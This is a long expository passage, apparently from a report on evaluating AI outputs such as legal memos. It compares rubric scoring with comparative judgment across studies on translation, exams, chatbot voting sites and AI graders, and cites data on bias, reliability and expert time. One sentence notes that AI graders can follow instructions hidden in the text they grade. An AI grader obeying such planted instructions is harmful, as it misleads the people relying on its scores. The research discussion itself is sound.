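Research on machine translation can separate the effect of seeing two outputs together from the effect of choosing between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators use three formats to judge machine translations of news. In the standard format, the translator reads one translation, marks every error, and labels its category and severity. Each error adds penalty points, usually five for a major error and one for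 a minor one, much like a rubric made only of deductions. The second format is the same, except that the translator sees two translations of the passage side by side. In the third and simplest format, the translator sees both translations and says which is better, or that they are about the same, without marking errors.

The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. For each format, the table shows how much they agreed on which of two translations was better (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) and how often the format produced a tie.

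| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing without marking errors barely improved on the standard format. The largest gain came from showing translators two translations together and still asking them to mark every error. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas a translator who only chooses has to weigh accuracy against style in their head.

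Seeing both translations also made the marking more consistent. When the same faulty words appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, translators marked the error consistently 27 per cent of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68 per cent of the time if they saw them side by side. The German figures were 45 and 79 per cent. In a sample of 50 Chinese passages, the researchers found that many of the accuracy errors marked in the side-by-side format had gone unmarked in the standard one.

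The improvement is not all due to the format, because the translators did the standard marking in 2023 and the other two in 2024. Consistency also rose between translations they never saw together, from 27 to 47 per cent for Chinese and from 46 to 64 per cent for German. The researchers suggest that seeing pairs may have sharpened the translators' standards generally, but another year of practice could have had the same effect. The further gain for translations shown together, about 20 points for Chinese and 16 for German, is better evidence that the display itself helped.

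Passage length matters when applying these findings to memos. In the choice-only format, agreement on German translations fell from 0.31 for passages of about 11 words to 0.16 for passages of about 129 words. For the longest passages, agreement was higher, at 0.23, when judges marked one translation at a time. The German result fits the concern that judges struggle to hold two long texts in mind. However, the pattern was less clear in Chinese, and even the longest passages were far shorter than a legal memo.

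The format made little difference to the ranking of translation systems. All three formats produced the same winner in all five pairs of Chinese-to-English systems and in four of the five English-to-German pairs. In the remaining pair, the choice-only result could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that the choice-only format cost about a third less than standard marking, so it was a reasonable option for someone who needed only the ranking.

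A newer format keeps absolute scores but shows several outputs at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators view one to four English-to-Japanese translations on a screen, mark the errors, and score each translation from 0 to 100, with written descriptions of what the scores mean. With three translations instead of one, the average time per translated passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. A fourth translation brought no further gain. The translators may have saved some of that time by working less thoroughly, since they marked 1.5 errors per passage instead of 1.9. They also scored a translation slightly lower when a stronger one was on the screen.

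### Is it the choice or the company?

Across these studies, experts gave somewhat more consistent verdicts when they saw outputs together. The evidence that they should also choose a winner instead of scoring is much weaker. In the German translations, adding a second output while keeping the error marking raised agreement far more than choosing a winner did, and the Japanese trial improved agreement without asking anyone to choose. Only JudgmentBench checked the verdicts against an intended order of quality, while the other trials measured only agreement. Output length may explain most of comparison's success in JudgmentBench.

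Benton and Gallacher found no such benefit from placing two school essays side by side, perhaps because differences between essays are less likely to reveal errors than differences between translations. Two translations of one sentence should mean the same thing, so where they differ, one may be wrong, and the translator knows where to look. Two essays on the same question can take entirely different approaches without either being at fault. AI outputs range between these extremes. A lawyer can check two contract summaries against each other clause by clause, and the second may help the lawyer notice what the first omitted. Two legal strategies have fewer parts that correspond, so there is less reason to expect that a second memo will help the lawyer judge the first.

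## Which biases does each method let in?

Comparative judgment removes biases that come from how an individual judge uses a scoring scale. Neither method removes a preference that most judges share, and adding judges makes its effect on the ranking more certain. Suppose the shorter of two memos is slightly better, but each lawyer has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the longer one because of its length. A majority of 17 lawyers then picks the worse memo about 66 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84 per cent. Similarly, if every marker using a rubric gives a memo two extra points for length, the average of a hundred markers' scores is also two points too high.

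### Private scales

When one judge compares both pieces, the judge's severity cancels out, and so does any tendency to avoid extreme marks. Suppose a cautious marker only gives marks from 9 to 12 out of 20, while a colleague uses the whole range. If the cautious marker gives the best memo 12 and the colleague gives a middling one 14, the middling memo ranks higher. A judge who compares the two memos directly only has to say which is better, so the range of marks they would use doesn't matter. Rubric scores need a statistical correction to stretch the cautious marker's range, which carries the risks that Wang and Shah describe.

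Individual graders can differ widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script on an 18-point scale, with a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Rubrics bring graders closer together, but Nagl reports that graders who use them still differ in severity and read the same criteria differently.

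Averaging several graders' scores greatly reduces the effect of such differences. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Other studies in the review found that law grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If the 17 professors shared those preferences, their average contained them too, and nobody could detect them from the reliability of 0.96.

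### Halo effects

Scores on separate criteria tend to rise and fall together. Some of this overlap is real, because well-organised essays are often well developed too, so it is hard to tell how much is a halo effect. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, separated the two by changing who gave the scores. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one trait of 2,000 school essays: development, organisation, voice or the conventions of writing. A fifth group scored all four traits.

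When different people scored each trait, the correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. When the same people scored all four traits, every correlation was higher, and the range was 0.55 to 0.75. The researchers estimated that halo may have inflated the correlations by as much as 16 to 24 per cent. Raters who scored all four traits also agreed less with each other on each one. The researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, but the groups performed similarly in training.

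Much of the overlap remained even with separate raters. After allowing for measurement error, Lai and colleagues could distinguish at most two qualities, conventions and everything else, and even these correlated at 0.85. Four scores may therefore contain little more information than two.

Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that, in a large testing programme for narrative writing, the rubric's usual grid layout produced a pattern that researchers would normally take for a halo effect. Halo effects are hard to detect afterwards. Eckes and Jin (2022) tried a statistical model designed to identify raters who show them. The model flagged three possible cases in one of their two studies, but fitted the data no better than a standard model without halo.

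Giving each criterion to a different person prevents halo more reliably, but it takes more people. An overseer using an AI grader can do something similar by having it score each criterion in a separate call. This may not remove halo completely, because the grader still reads the whole memo each time. Lai and colleagues found signs of a common influence even among raters who each scored a single trait.

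A comparative judge gives one verdict on the whole piece, so there are no separate scores for the halo effect to distort. But an obvious flaw can still count for too much. Jansen and colleagues added spelling errors to essays by learners of English and had 51 trainee teachers rate them on holistic and analytic scales. The errors lowered the ratings of almost every quality of the text. In comparative judgment, the same errors would probably make an essay lose some comparisons it would otherwise win.

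### Drift, order and contrast

A marker using a rubric may become harsher over a long session, or gradually change what they count as "sufficient analysis". As Nagl notes, hiding scripts with known scores among the others can reveal a change in severity. Comparative judgment cancels out a change in severity, but not a change in what the judge values. If a lawyer rewards bold analysis in the morning and caution in the afternoon, the two sets of choices measure different things. An organiser can check for this by repeating some of the morning's pairs at the end of the day.

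AI graders can also give different results from one run to the next. Nagl recommends using a fixed version of the model and running it several times.

Order affects the two methods in different ways. Laming argues that the previous script may influence a rubric marker. Nagl cites evidence that graders move towards another marker's grade if they have already seen it, so a second marker should work without seeing the first marker's result. A comparative judge may favour the first or second piece in a pair because of its position.

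Voters on one public website show no such tendency. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The answer labelled A won 49.94 per cent of the time. These voters saw fairly short answers side by side, though, so the result may not hold for a lawyer who reads two long memos one after the other.

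Some AI graders have a strong position bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of their tests partly for this reason. They showed each pair to the remaining graders in both orders and combined the results. They also had AI graders rank three answers at once. Replacing the third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. Showing an AI grader only two answers at a time avoids this problem.

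### Length and formatting in public votes

Most of the evidence on what sways people when they compare AI outputs comes from voting sites. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives results from a site where users can choose either answer or call both good or both bad. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the alternative won 20 per cent of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Users also tended to prefer answers that had more formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay as a sign of more careful thought.

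As with the lawyers in JudgmentBench, a preference for length is not necessarily a bias. Voting sites nevertheless try to separate style from substance with a statistical correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Chatbot Arena, another voting site, added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + *γd*

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores, *d* is how much longer A's answer is, in standard deviations, and *γ* is a weight that the program estimates from the votes. Suppose A's answers are always one standard deviation longer and A beats B 60 per cent of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. LMSYS estimated *γ* at about 0.25. Subtracting this length effect leaves a lead of 0.16, so A would be expected to win 54 per cent of the time at equal length.

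The same method can correct for several features at once. In the Chatbot Arena data, length mattered most, and the weights for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Zilinskas and colleagues included more features and found that many of them overlap. When their model included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning. Adding length, vocabulary and sentence structure reduced this to 11 per cent, because longer answers also tend to contain more bold text. In the larger model, the figures were 8.3 per cent for length and 16.8 per cent for variety of vocabulary.

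An 11 per cent improvement in the odds makes little difference to any one vote, raising the chance of winning an even match from 50 to 52.6 per cent. Over many votes, it can change a ranking considerably. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

It is less clear that the corrected ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models. Correcting for formatting gave 0.70, and the full correction gave 0.64. The drop from correcting for formatting could easily be chance, but the results provide no evidence that correction brings the ranking closer to the models' capabilities. If better models also write longer and clearer answers, the correction removes some of their real advantage. The researchers recommend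 publishing both rankings.

People who give scores also respond to length and formatting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*) analysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. The ratings were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the language of refusals as to text features chosen to represent what the participants had been asked about, such as factuality and helpfulness. The participants had no rubric and usually rated several responses to the same prompt, so the study does not show how someone would score a single memo against written criteria.

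The participants also differed in how much they cared about length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings. Participants therefore share some preference for length but differ in its strength, and averaging their ratings removes only the differences.

The evidence on tone is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite work in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. But in *Mind the Style* (2026), people rated a friendly chatbot and a direct one about equally helpful, averaging 6.16 and 5.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

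### Handwriting, gaps and dialect

Vote data cannot fully separate style from quality, but an experiment can change one feature and keep the rest the same. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham did this with scripts from a GCSE exam in physical education. Volunteers copied out 40 scripts, ten for each of four changes, none of which should have raised the mark under the mark scheme. Ten experienced examiners then ranked the scripts in packs of four, and the researchers turned the rankings into a scale.

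| Change to the script | Approximate effect, in marks out of 60 | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easier handwriting | +4.7 | 5.4% |
| Wrong answers replaced with blanks | −5.2 | 2.6% |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | 44% |
| Neater appearance | +1.0 | 78% |

Earlier studies of exam-board marking found no effect of handwriting, so a detailed mark scheme may protect against handwriting bias. However, this experiment had no group of markers for a direct comparison, and the handwriting was unusually hard to read.

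Handwriting matters little for AI outputs, but the judges' preference for wrong answers over blanks may matter a great deal. Both earn zero under the mark scheme. If lawyers react the same way, comparison could favour a memo that invents an answer over one that leaves the question open. A rubric can prevent this by deducting points for invented facts, as Harvey's does, but only if the marker notices them.

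There is less evidence on bias against particular groups of writers. Nagl cites studies in which grades in German state law exams differed by the candidate's gender and the origin of their name. Neither Chambers and Cunningham nor Jansen and colleagues varied dialect, so their experiments do not show whether judges favour writing that sounds like their own. A rubric with marks for "correct" language might penalise a dialect openly, so that a colleague could challenge the criterion, while a comparative judge could apply the same penalty without leaving any record.

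### What sways AI graders

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features influence comparisons or scores more. They first recorded which of two chatbot answers an AI grader preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing the facts. They asked the grader again and counted how often it switched to the rewritten answer.

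| Style added to the losing answer | Preferences reversed, comparison | Preferences reversed, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Another of their tests, using pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions equally well, suggests why. The right verdict was a tie. When the AI graders scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs. When they compared the answers, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt allowed it. In the remaining pairs, they had only irrelevant differences on which to base their choice of winner.

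Coarse scores may resist small biases because they miss small differences of any kind. A confident tone worth a third of a point will often leave a whole-number score unchanged, but so will a real improvement of the same size. Separate scores did detect larger faults in this experiment. When one answer broke an instruction, making that answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate but barely affected the accuracy of scores.

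The researchers used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, which are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current graders. They tested no human judges. In the experiments on people, Jansen and colleagues tested only ratings, and Chambers and Cunningham tested only comparisons. The gap between 35 and 9 per cent is therefore evidence about AI graders, and it may be larger or smaller for lawyers.

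A well-designed scoring system can be hard to sway. Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested one in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that marks short answers about workplace and student dilemmas from 1 to 5. Language models pick out relevant behaviour in each answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a statistical formula turns these features into a score. They altered 545 answers in various ways and rescored them.

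| Change to the answer | Mean score (3.11 before) | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in full | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| Rewritten about six school grades simpler | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| 30% of characters garbled | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters garbled | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
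| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer and had no effect on the average score. Repeating the whole answer lowered scores here, although it had raised them by almost a full point on a six-point scale with an older kind of automated scorer.

The system had more trouble with answers to the wrong question. When the two questions tested the same skill, only 13 per cent of these answers received the minimum score, probably because they still contained some of the behaviour the system scores. A legal rubric could have a similar weakness if it gives points for mentioning a doctrine whether or not the doctrine applies.

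Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. They examined only one system and did not try comparisons, so their results show that separate scoring can resist padding, but not that it resists padding better than comparison does. Nagl is less optimistic about AI graders in general, citing evidence that they favour long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. The review concludes that no AI grader with a rubric is yet robust to manipulation.

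### What the remedies can fix

Hiding the name of the author or model prevents judges from reacting to it. Voting sites do this until the user has voted. Judges can still be swayed by length or tone, and an experienced judge may recognise a model by its style. An organiser can also remove bold text and headings before judging, but this is unfair to outputs where layout is part of the task, such as a checklist for closing a deal.

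Position bias is the easiest bias to remove. If being shown first adds a fixed amount to an output's log-odds of winning, showing each pair equally often in both orders cancels the effect. Randomizing the order does the same on average, though chance imbalances remain when there are few comparisons.

Length is harder to deal with, and the reversed-length test on lawyers suggests that it can decide the result. Judges could compare only memos of similar length, but then short memos would never be compared with long ones. The comparisons would form something close to a chain from the shortest memo to the longest, and errors would build up along it. Giving every model the same word limit before it writes avoids this problem and works for both methods. The limit has to leave enough room for a complete answer, or it will penalise thorough work.

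Warning judges about a bias can reduce it. In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues told participants about the effect of spelling errors, and their ratings became less biased. Chambers and Cunningham recommend training for comparative judges too, but caution that they might overcompensate.

Checks for misfitting judges do not detect a bias that most judges share, because they measure how far each judge departs from the group. All ten of Chambers and Cunningham's judges had acceptable scores on the main check, even though blank answers and probably handwriting influenced the results. If nine out of ten judges favour long memos, the check is most likely to flag the tenth. Removing that judge would make the bias worse, and a model trained on the remaining verdicts may learn to write longer memos.

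Statistical correction can reduce a shared bias, but the overseer first has to know how much of the preference for length is bias. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that measuring this requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. An overseer can run a small one by adding padded copies of some memos to the set. If judges choose the padded copy over the original 60 per cent of the time, padding raises the log-odds of being chosen by about 0.41. The overseer can use that figure in the correction instead of an estimate from ordinary votes, which mixes the effects of length and quality. This figure may understate the bias, because padding can also make a memo worse to read. With rubric scoring, the overseer can give the two versions to different markers and compare the average scores.

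## What does each method cost in expert time?

Extra judges improve both methods, so a fair comparison gives each the same number of expert hours. When people do all the judging and every piece needs its own score, comparative judgment usually takes more expert time. In the trial by Walland and Benton, comparative judgment took about twice as many hours as a simplified rubric to predict students' other results equally well.

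### A thousand essays, four ways

Walland and Benton recruited 15 examiners from the pool that normally marks GCSE English Language. They split 450 essays from the 2019 exam into three sets of 150 with the same spread of marks, one set for each new method. For comparative judgment, each examiner judged 100 pairs, so each essay appeared 20 times. For rank ordering, examiners sorted packs of ten essays from best to worst, and each essay appeared in eight packs. Levels-only marking used the simplified rubric, which leaves out exact marks within each level. Five examiners marked each essay, giving up to six points for content and organisation and up to four for technical accuracy.

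The researchers compared these methods with ordinary marking, in which one person applies the full analytic mark scheme. They took those marks from the exam itself and estimated the time from the marking software's records. An analytic mark took 8.92 minutes on average, a levels-only mark 3.13, a comparison 3.65, and a pack of ten 30.58. For 1,000 essays, the totals are:

one analytic mark each: 1,000 × 8.92 minutes = 149 hours

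two levels-only marks each: 2,000 × 3.13 minutes = 104 hours

ten appearances each in comparisons, two essays at a time: 5,000 × 3.65 minutes = 304 hours

To find out how much those hours improve the scores, Walland and Benton discarded judgments at random, recalculated the scores, and correlated them with the students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
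|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 (earlier research) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only marking | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only marking | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Comparative judgment | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparative judgment | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparative judgment | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
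| Comparative judgment | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

A levels-only mark took about a third of the time of an analytic mark and predicted the other essay almost as well (0.62, against 0.63 for the analytic marks on the same essays). Choosing an exact mark within a level therefore seems to take a lot of time and add little. The time saved can be used for more markers. Three levels-only marks took about as long as one analytic mark and raised the predictive value to 0.71, which comparative judgment reached only after 304 hours.

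The differences in predictive value between the new methods could be due to chance, so their ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Only two were clearly better than single analytic marking: levels-only marking with at least three markers, and comparative judgment with all its data. The study used different essays for each method so that examiners would not speed up by recognising them, but this made the comparison less precise. It may also have put rank ordering at a disadvantage, because even the original marks for its set of essays predicted the other essay slightly less well.

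The reliability figures aren't strictly comparable either. For comparisons and rankings, they apply to a scale produced by a statistical model, while for levels-only marking they apply to the marks. The analytic figures come from a study of 11-year-olds' writing. The timings are also hard to compare, because the analytic markers were working on a real exam and the others were in a trial with much less pressure. Individual speeds varied widely too. One examiner took a median of 38 seconds per pair, and another took nearly six and a half minutes.

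The other essay had been marked with a mark scheme, which might have favoured methods that use one. In follow-up research, Walland, Benton and a colleague scored that essay with comparative judgment instead, and the predictive value of the comparisons did not change.

### When is comparing cheaper?

Comparing two essays takes an examiner 3.65 minutes, or about 1.8 minutes per essay, while one analytic mark takes 8.92 minutes. But each essay needs many comparisons, and ten comparisons add up to 18.3 minutes per essay. Comparative judgment is quicker than one analytic mark only if each essay appears in fewer than about 4.9 comparisons. With so few comparisons, its reliability in the trial was somewhere between 0.38 and 0.58.

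The lawyers' times in JudgmentBench give the same limit of 4.9 appearances. Comparing was quicker per judgment, as Yang and colleagues say, but an overseer who wants a reliable score for every memo would lose that advantage.

Comparative judgment would still save expert time when an overseer is choosing between two models. Suppose each model has answered the same 100 tasks. One comparison per task takes about 6 hours at the Cambridge examiners' speed. Scoring all 200 answers takes about 30 hours with the full mark scheme, or 10 with levels only. Each answer can appear in one comparison rather than ten because all 100 comparisons help to show which model is better.

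No More Marking, which sells comparative judgment to schools, claims the method saves time even when every essay needs a score. Its *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays* allows ten minutes to mark an essay with a rubric, or five hours for a class of 30. The company recommends that each essay appear in 20 comparisons, which makes 300 comparisons for the class. At 30 seconds each, they take two and a half hours.

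The result depends almost entirely on each comparison taking 30 seconds. At the Cambridge examiners' speed, 300 comparisons would take more than 18 hours. Comparative judgment is faster than ten-minute marking only if the teacher makes each comparison in less than a minute. That may be realistic for a young child's story, but a lawyer who has to check two long memos for legal errors will need much longer.

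### Writing the rubric

Besides judging the work, someone has to write the rubric, try it on real work and teach markers to use it. This can be a large job. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, its test of how well language models answer health questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. In one example from *HealthBench*, an answer earns five points if it explains why the patient needs insulin. If each criterion took five minutes to write and check, the full set would take about 4,000 hours, or about 15 hours per physician.

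Physicians wrote these criteria for particular conversations, so the criterion about insulin is useless for a question about back pain. It can be reused whenever a new model answers the same question, which suits a benchmark. The GCSE mark scheme is more general, and examiners use it for essay questions in two different exams.

A rubric pays for itself once it has saved more judging time than it took to prepare:

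number of outputs needed = preparation time / judging time saved per output

In the Cambridge trial, three levels-only marks per essay had the same predictive value as ten appearances in comparisons, but took 9.4 minutes instead of 18.3. At a saving of 8.9 minutes per essay, a rubric that took 20 hours to prepare would make up that time after about 135 essays. At the same saving per answer, a rubric written in two hours for a single legal task would do so after about 14 answers. A rubric that is slow to apply may never make up its preparation time. Two analytic marks take 17.8 minutes per essay, so 20 hours of preparation would take about 2,900 essays to recover.

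Comparative judgment also needs some preparation, but probably less, because judges can start with a short instruction and nobody has to write a detailed mark scheme. Walland and Benton did not measure how long training and monitoring take under each method, and their examiners had all marked this subject for the previous three years. With newly recruited judges, the difference in expert time could be smaller.

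A marker's scores on separate criteria give the writer at least a rough idea of what went wrong, but a comparative judge has to write any explanation as an extra step. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays*, point out that this takes time and may lead judges to assess each feature separately instead of the whole essay.

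### Adding new work to an old scale

Scoring a memo with a rubric takes the same time whether it arrives in January or March. In comparative judgment, someone has to compare the March memo with memos already on the scale. Each comparison then includes only one new memo instead of two, so the time per new memo doubles. At the Cambridge examiners' speed, ten comparisons for one late essay take 36.5 minutes, compared with 18.3 minutes per essay when the whole set is new.

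De Vrindt and colleagues describe a method in which judges first compare every pair of pieces in a small calibration set, and a program then pairs each new piece with members of that set. For a set of 20 essays, the first stage takes 190 comparisons, or nearly 12 hours. Comparing a new essay with well-matched essays provides more information than comparing it with random ones, so it may need fewer than ten comparisons. The researchers think the method is efficient mainly when scored essays on the same assignment already exist, such as when students retake an exam.

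### AI graders that compare

AI graders can greatly reduce the human time comparative judgment requires. No More Marking recommends using AI for 90 per cent of the comparisons. A teacher with a class of 30 then makes 30 comparisons instead of 300, which takes 15 minutes at the company's assumed speed. Each essay still appears in two human comparisons, along with 18 by the AI grader.

No More Marking first had language models mark each piece separately. *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that those marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same students' scores on another assessment, compared with at least 0.7 for human comparisons. The company then had the models compare pieces instead.

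No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI grader agreed with 83 per cent of them. The company says two people typically agree about 85 per cent of the time. Half of the disagreements were of 15 points or less on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 were of more than 80 points. In history, where content matters more, agreement was 77 per cent, and each teacher spent just under 20 minutes judging.

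In a writing assessment for seven- and eight-year-olds, almost half the schools used AI judges and the rest used only teachers. The average score was 493 in both groups, though the AI-judged scores were less spread out. The schools chose whether to use AI, so the equal averages do not prove that both kinds of judge would give the same pupils the same scores.

No More Marking attributes the largest disagreements to human error, mostly caused by untidy handwriting, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. The company's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) explains that the AI sometimes improves a pupil's writing while transcribing it, so the grader judges a better piece than the pupil wrote. Outputs that are already typed avoid both problems.

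The human comparisons check the AI grader, but only weakly for any single class. Two appearances are far too few to score an essay reliably without the AI, and thirty comparisons give only a rough estimate of how often teacher and AI agree. If the true rate is 83 per cent, the observed rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower. The national figure is much more precise because it comes from more than 100,000 comparisons.

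An overseer also cannot assume that the 83 per cent agreement found on school writing would hold for legal memos. Agreement depends on how much the pieces differ in quality, and school writing varies widely. Lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time, so an AI grader could hardly have agreed with them much more often.

### Keeping people as the judges

De Vrindt and colleagues propose hybrid designs in which people still make every comparison, but software reduces the number needed. At the start of an exercise, nobody knows which essays are good, so many early comparisons pair essays of very different quality. A language model trained on previously scored essays can predict a score for each new one. The Bradley–Terry model then starts from this prediction and updates it as judges make their choices.

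In a simulation, this reduced the number of judgments needed for a reliability of 0.70 by 15 to 41 per cent. If the same reduction applied to the Cambridge trial, the 304 hours would fall to between 179 and 258, still more than the 157 hours for three levels-only marks. Making the predictions also requires scored essays to train on, which an overseer with a new kind of task won't have.

Software could also choose pairs that are easier to judge, such as essays of similar length and spelling, so that judges can concentrate on the argument. This is mostly a proposal so far. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers began by pairing essays with similar texts. This avoided the inflated reliability that adaptive pairing can cause, but was only slightly more efficient than random pairing.

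### AI graders with a rubric

Rubric scoring takes very little human time once an AI grader applies the rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested AI graders on school essays, biology answers and other tasks that experts had already scored. They also had non-experts score some of the same work.

| Task | Non-expert person | GPT-4.1 with a rubric |
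|---|---|---|
| 47 school essays | $300, 5 hours | $0.19, 10 seconds |
| 48 biology answers | $240, 4 hours | $0.16, 16 seconds |

The researchers measured accuracy by the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. On the essays, the people were off by about 16 per cent, and GPT-4.1 by about 3 percentage points less. On the biology answers, GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to the experts, but the difference could be due to chance. Only three people scored each set, and they earned $60 an hour. Even at pay typical of online marketplaces, the AI grader would have been at least 400 times cheaper.

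The simplest approach, giving the grader the whole rubric in one prompt, worked best overall. Splitting the essay rubric into smaller criteria made every model less accurate. Scoring each item in a separate call made the smaller models, but not the two larger ones, more accurate on the biology answers. An overseer who uses separate calls to prevent halo effects should therefore check that they don't reduce accuracy. The models in these tests are now old, and current ones may handle long rubrics differently.

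These results seem to conflict with No More Marking's failure to get language models to mark well. The way accuracy is measured may partly explain this. Suppose half the essays deserve a 3 out of 6 and half deserve a 4. A grader that gives every essay 3.5 is wrong by only half a point, a tenth of the range from 1 to 6, but it cannot tell the better essays from the worse ones. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports a milder form of this problem, in which AI graders pushed marks towards the middle and did worst at grade boundaries and with the strongest and weakest students. They gave the same degree band as human markers in 35 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the university.

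An overseer who wants to rank outputs should therefore check both the correlation with expert scores and the average error. Both checks require expert scores, and the RAND cost figures leave out the time experts spend producing those scores. For the biology answers, three experts with doctorates graded each of the 48 responses. Before trusting a grader that costs 16 cents, an overseer with a new task has to pay for similar expert work.

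### How much checking is left?

People may also have to check the AI grader's verdicts, which can use up much of the time the grader saves. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports initial results from a trial in British universities and colleges, which suggest that AI marking with human oversight may not save academics time in the long run. If a lecturer has to read the whole essay to check its mark, they still do most of the work of marking.

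People can do less checking if they focus on the answers where the grader seems unsure. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 46 students' answers to 130 questions and coding exercises. Language models graded each answer several times, and people regraded the answers on which the results were uncertain. The researchers report higher accuracy with less work. However, the method cannot catch a mistake that the grader makes every time. If the grader always accepts an invented case that a legal memo cites confidently, its grades will agree and the memo won't be sent to a lawyer for review.

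A random sample can reveal such mistakes. Rescoring 100 memos at 8.92 minutes each would take about 15 hours, whether the AI grader had scored 1,000 or 100,000. If the experts found no serious errors in the sample, the overseer could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below about 3 per cent. Up to 30 in every 1,000 memos could still be badly scored, and the sample would not show which ones.

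## Does the answer change for research reports, code and proofs?

The answer changes because judges comparing outputs penalise only the errors they notice. A research report can cite a source that does not support its claim, a program can pass its tests and still cause trouble for its maintainers, and a proof can read well and contain a false step. The harder such errors are to spot in an ordinary reading, the more it helps to give judges criteria for where to look.

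### Research reports

"Deep research" systems search the literature and write long reports with citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studies what experts' preferences between such reports reveal. It uses a benchmark of real computer science questions, on which an AI grader gives each report four scores. *Answer recall* is the share of necessary points the report covers, and *answer relevance* is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims attached to them, and *citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. The benchmark score is the average of the four.

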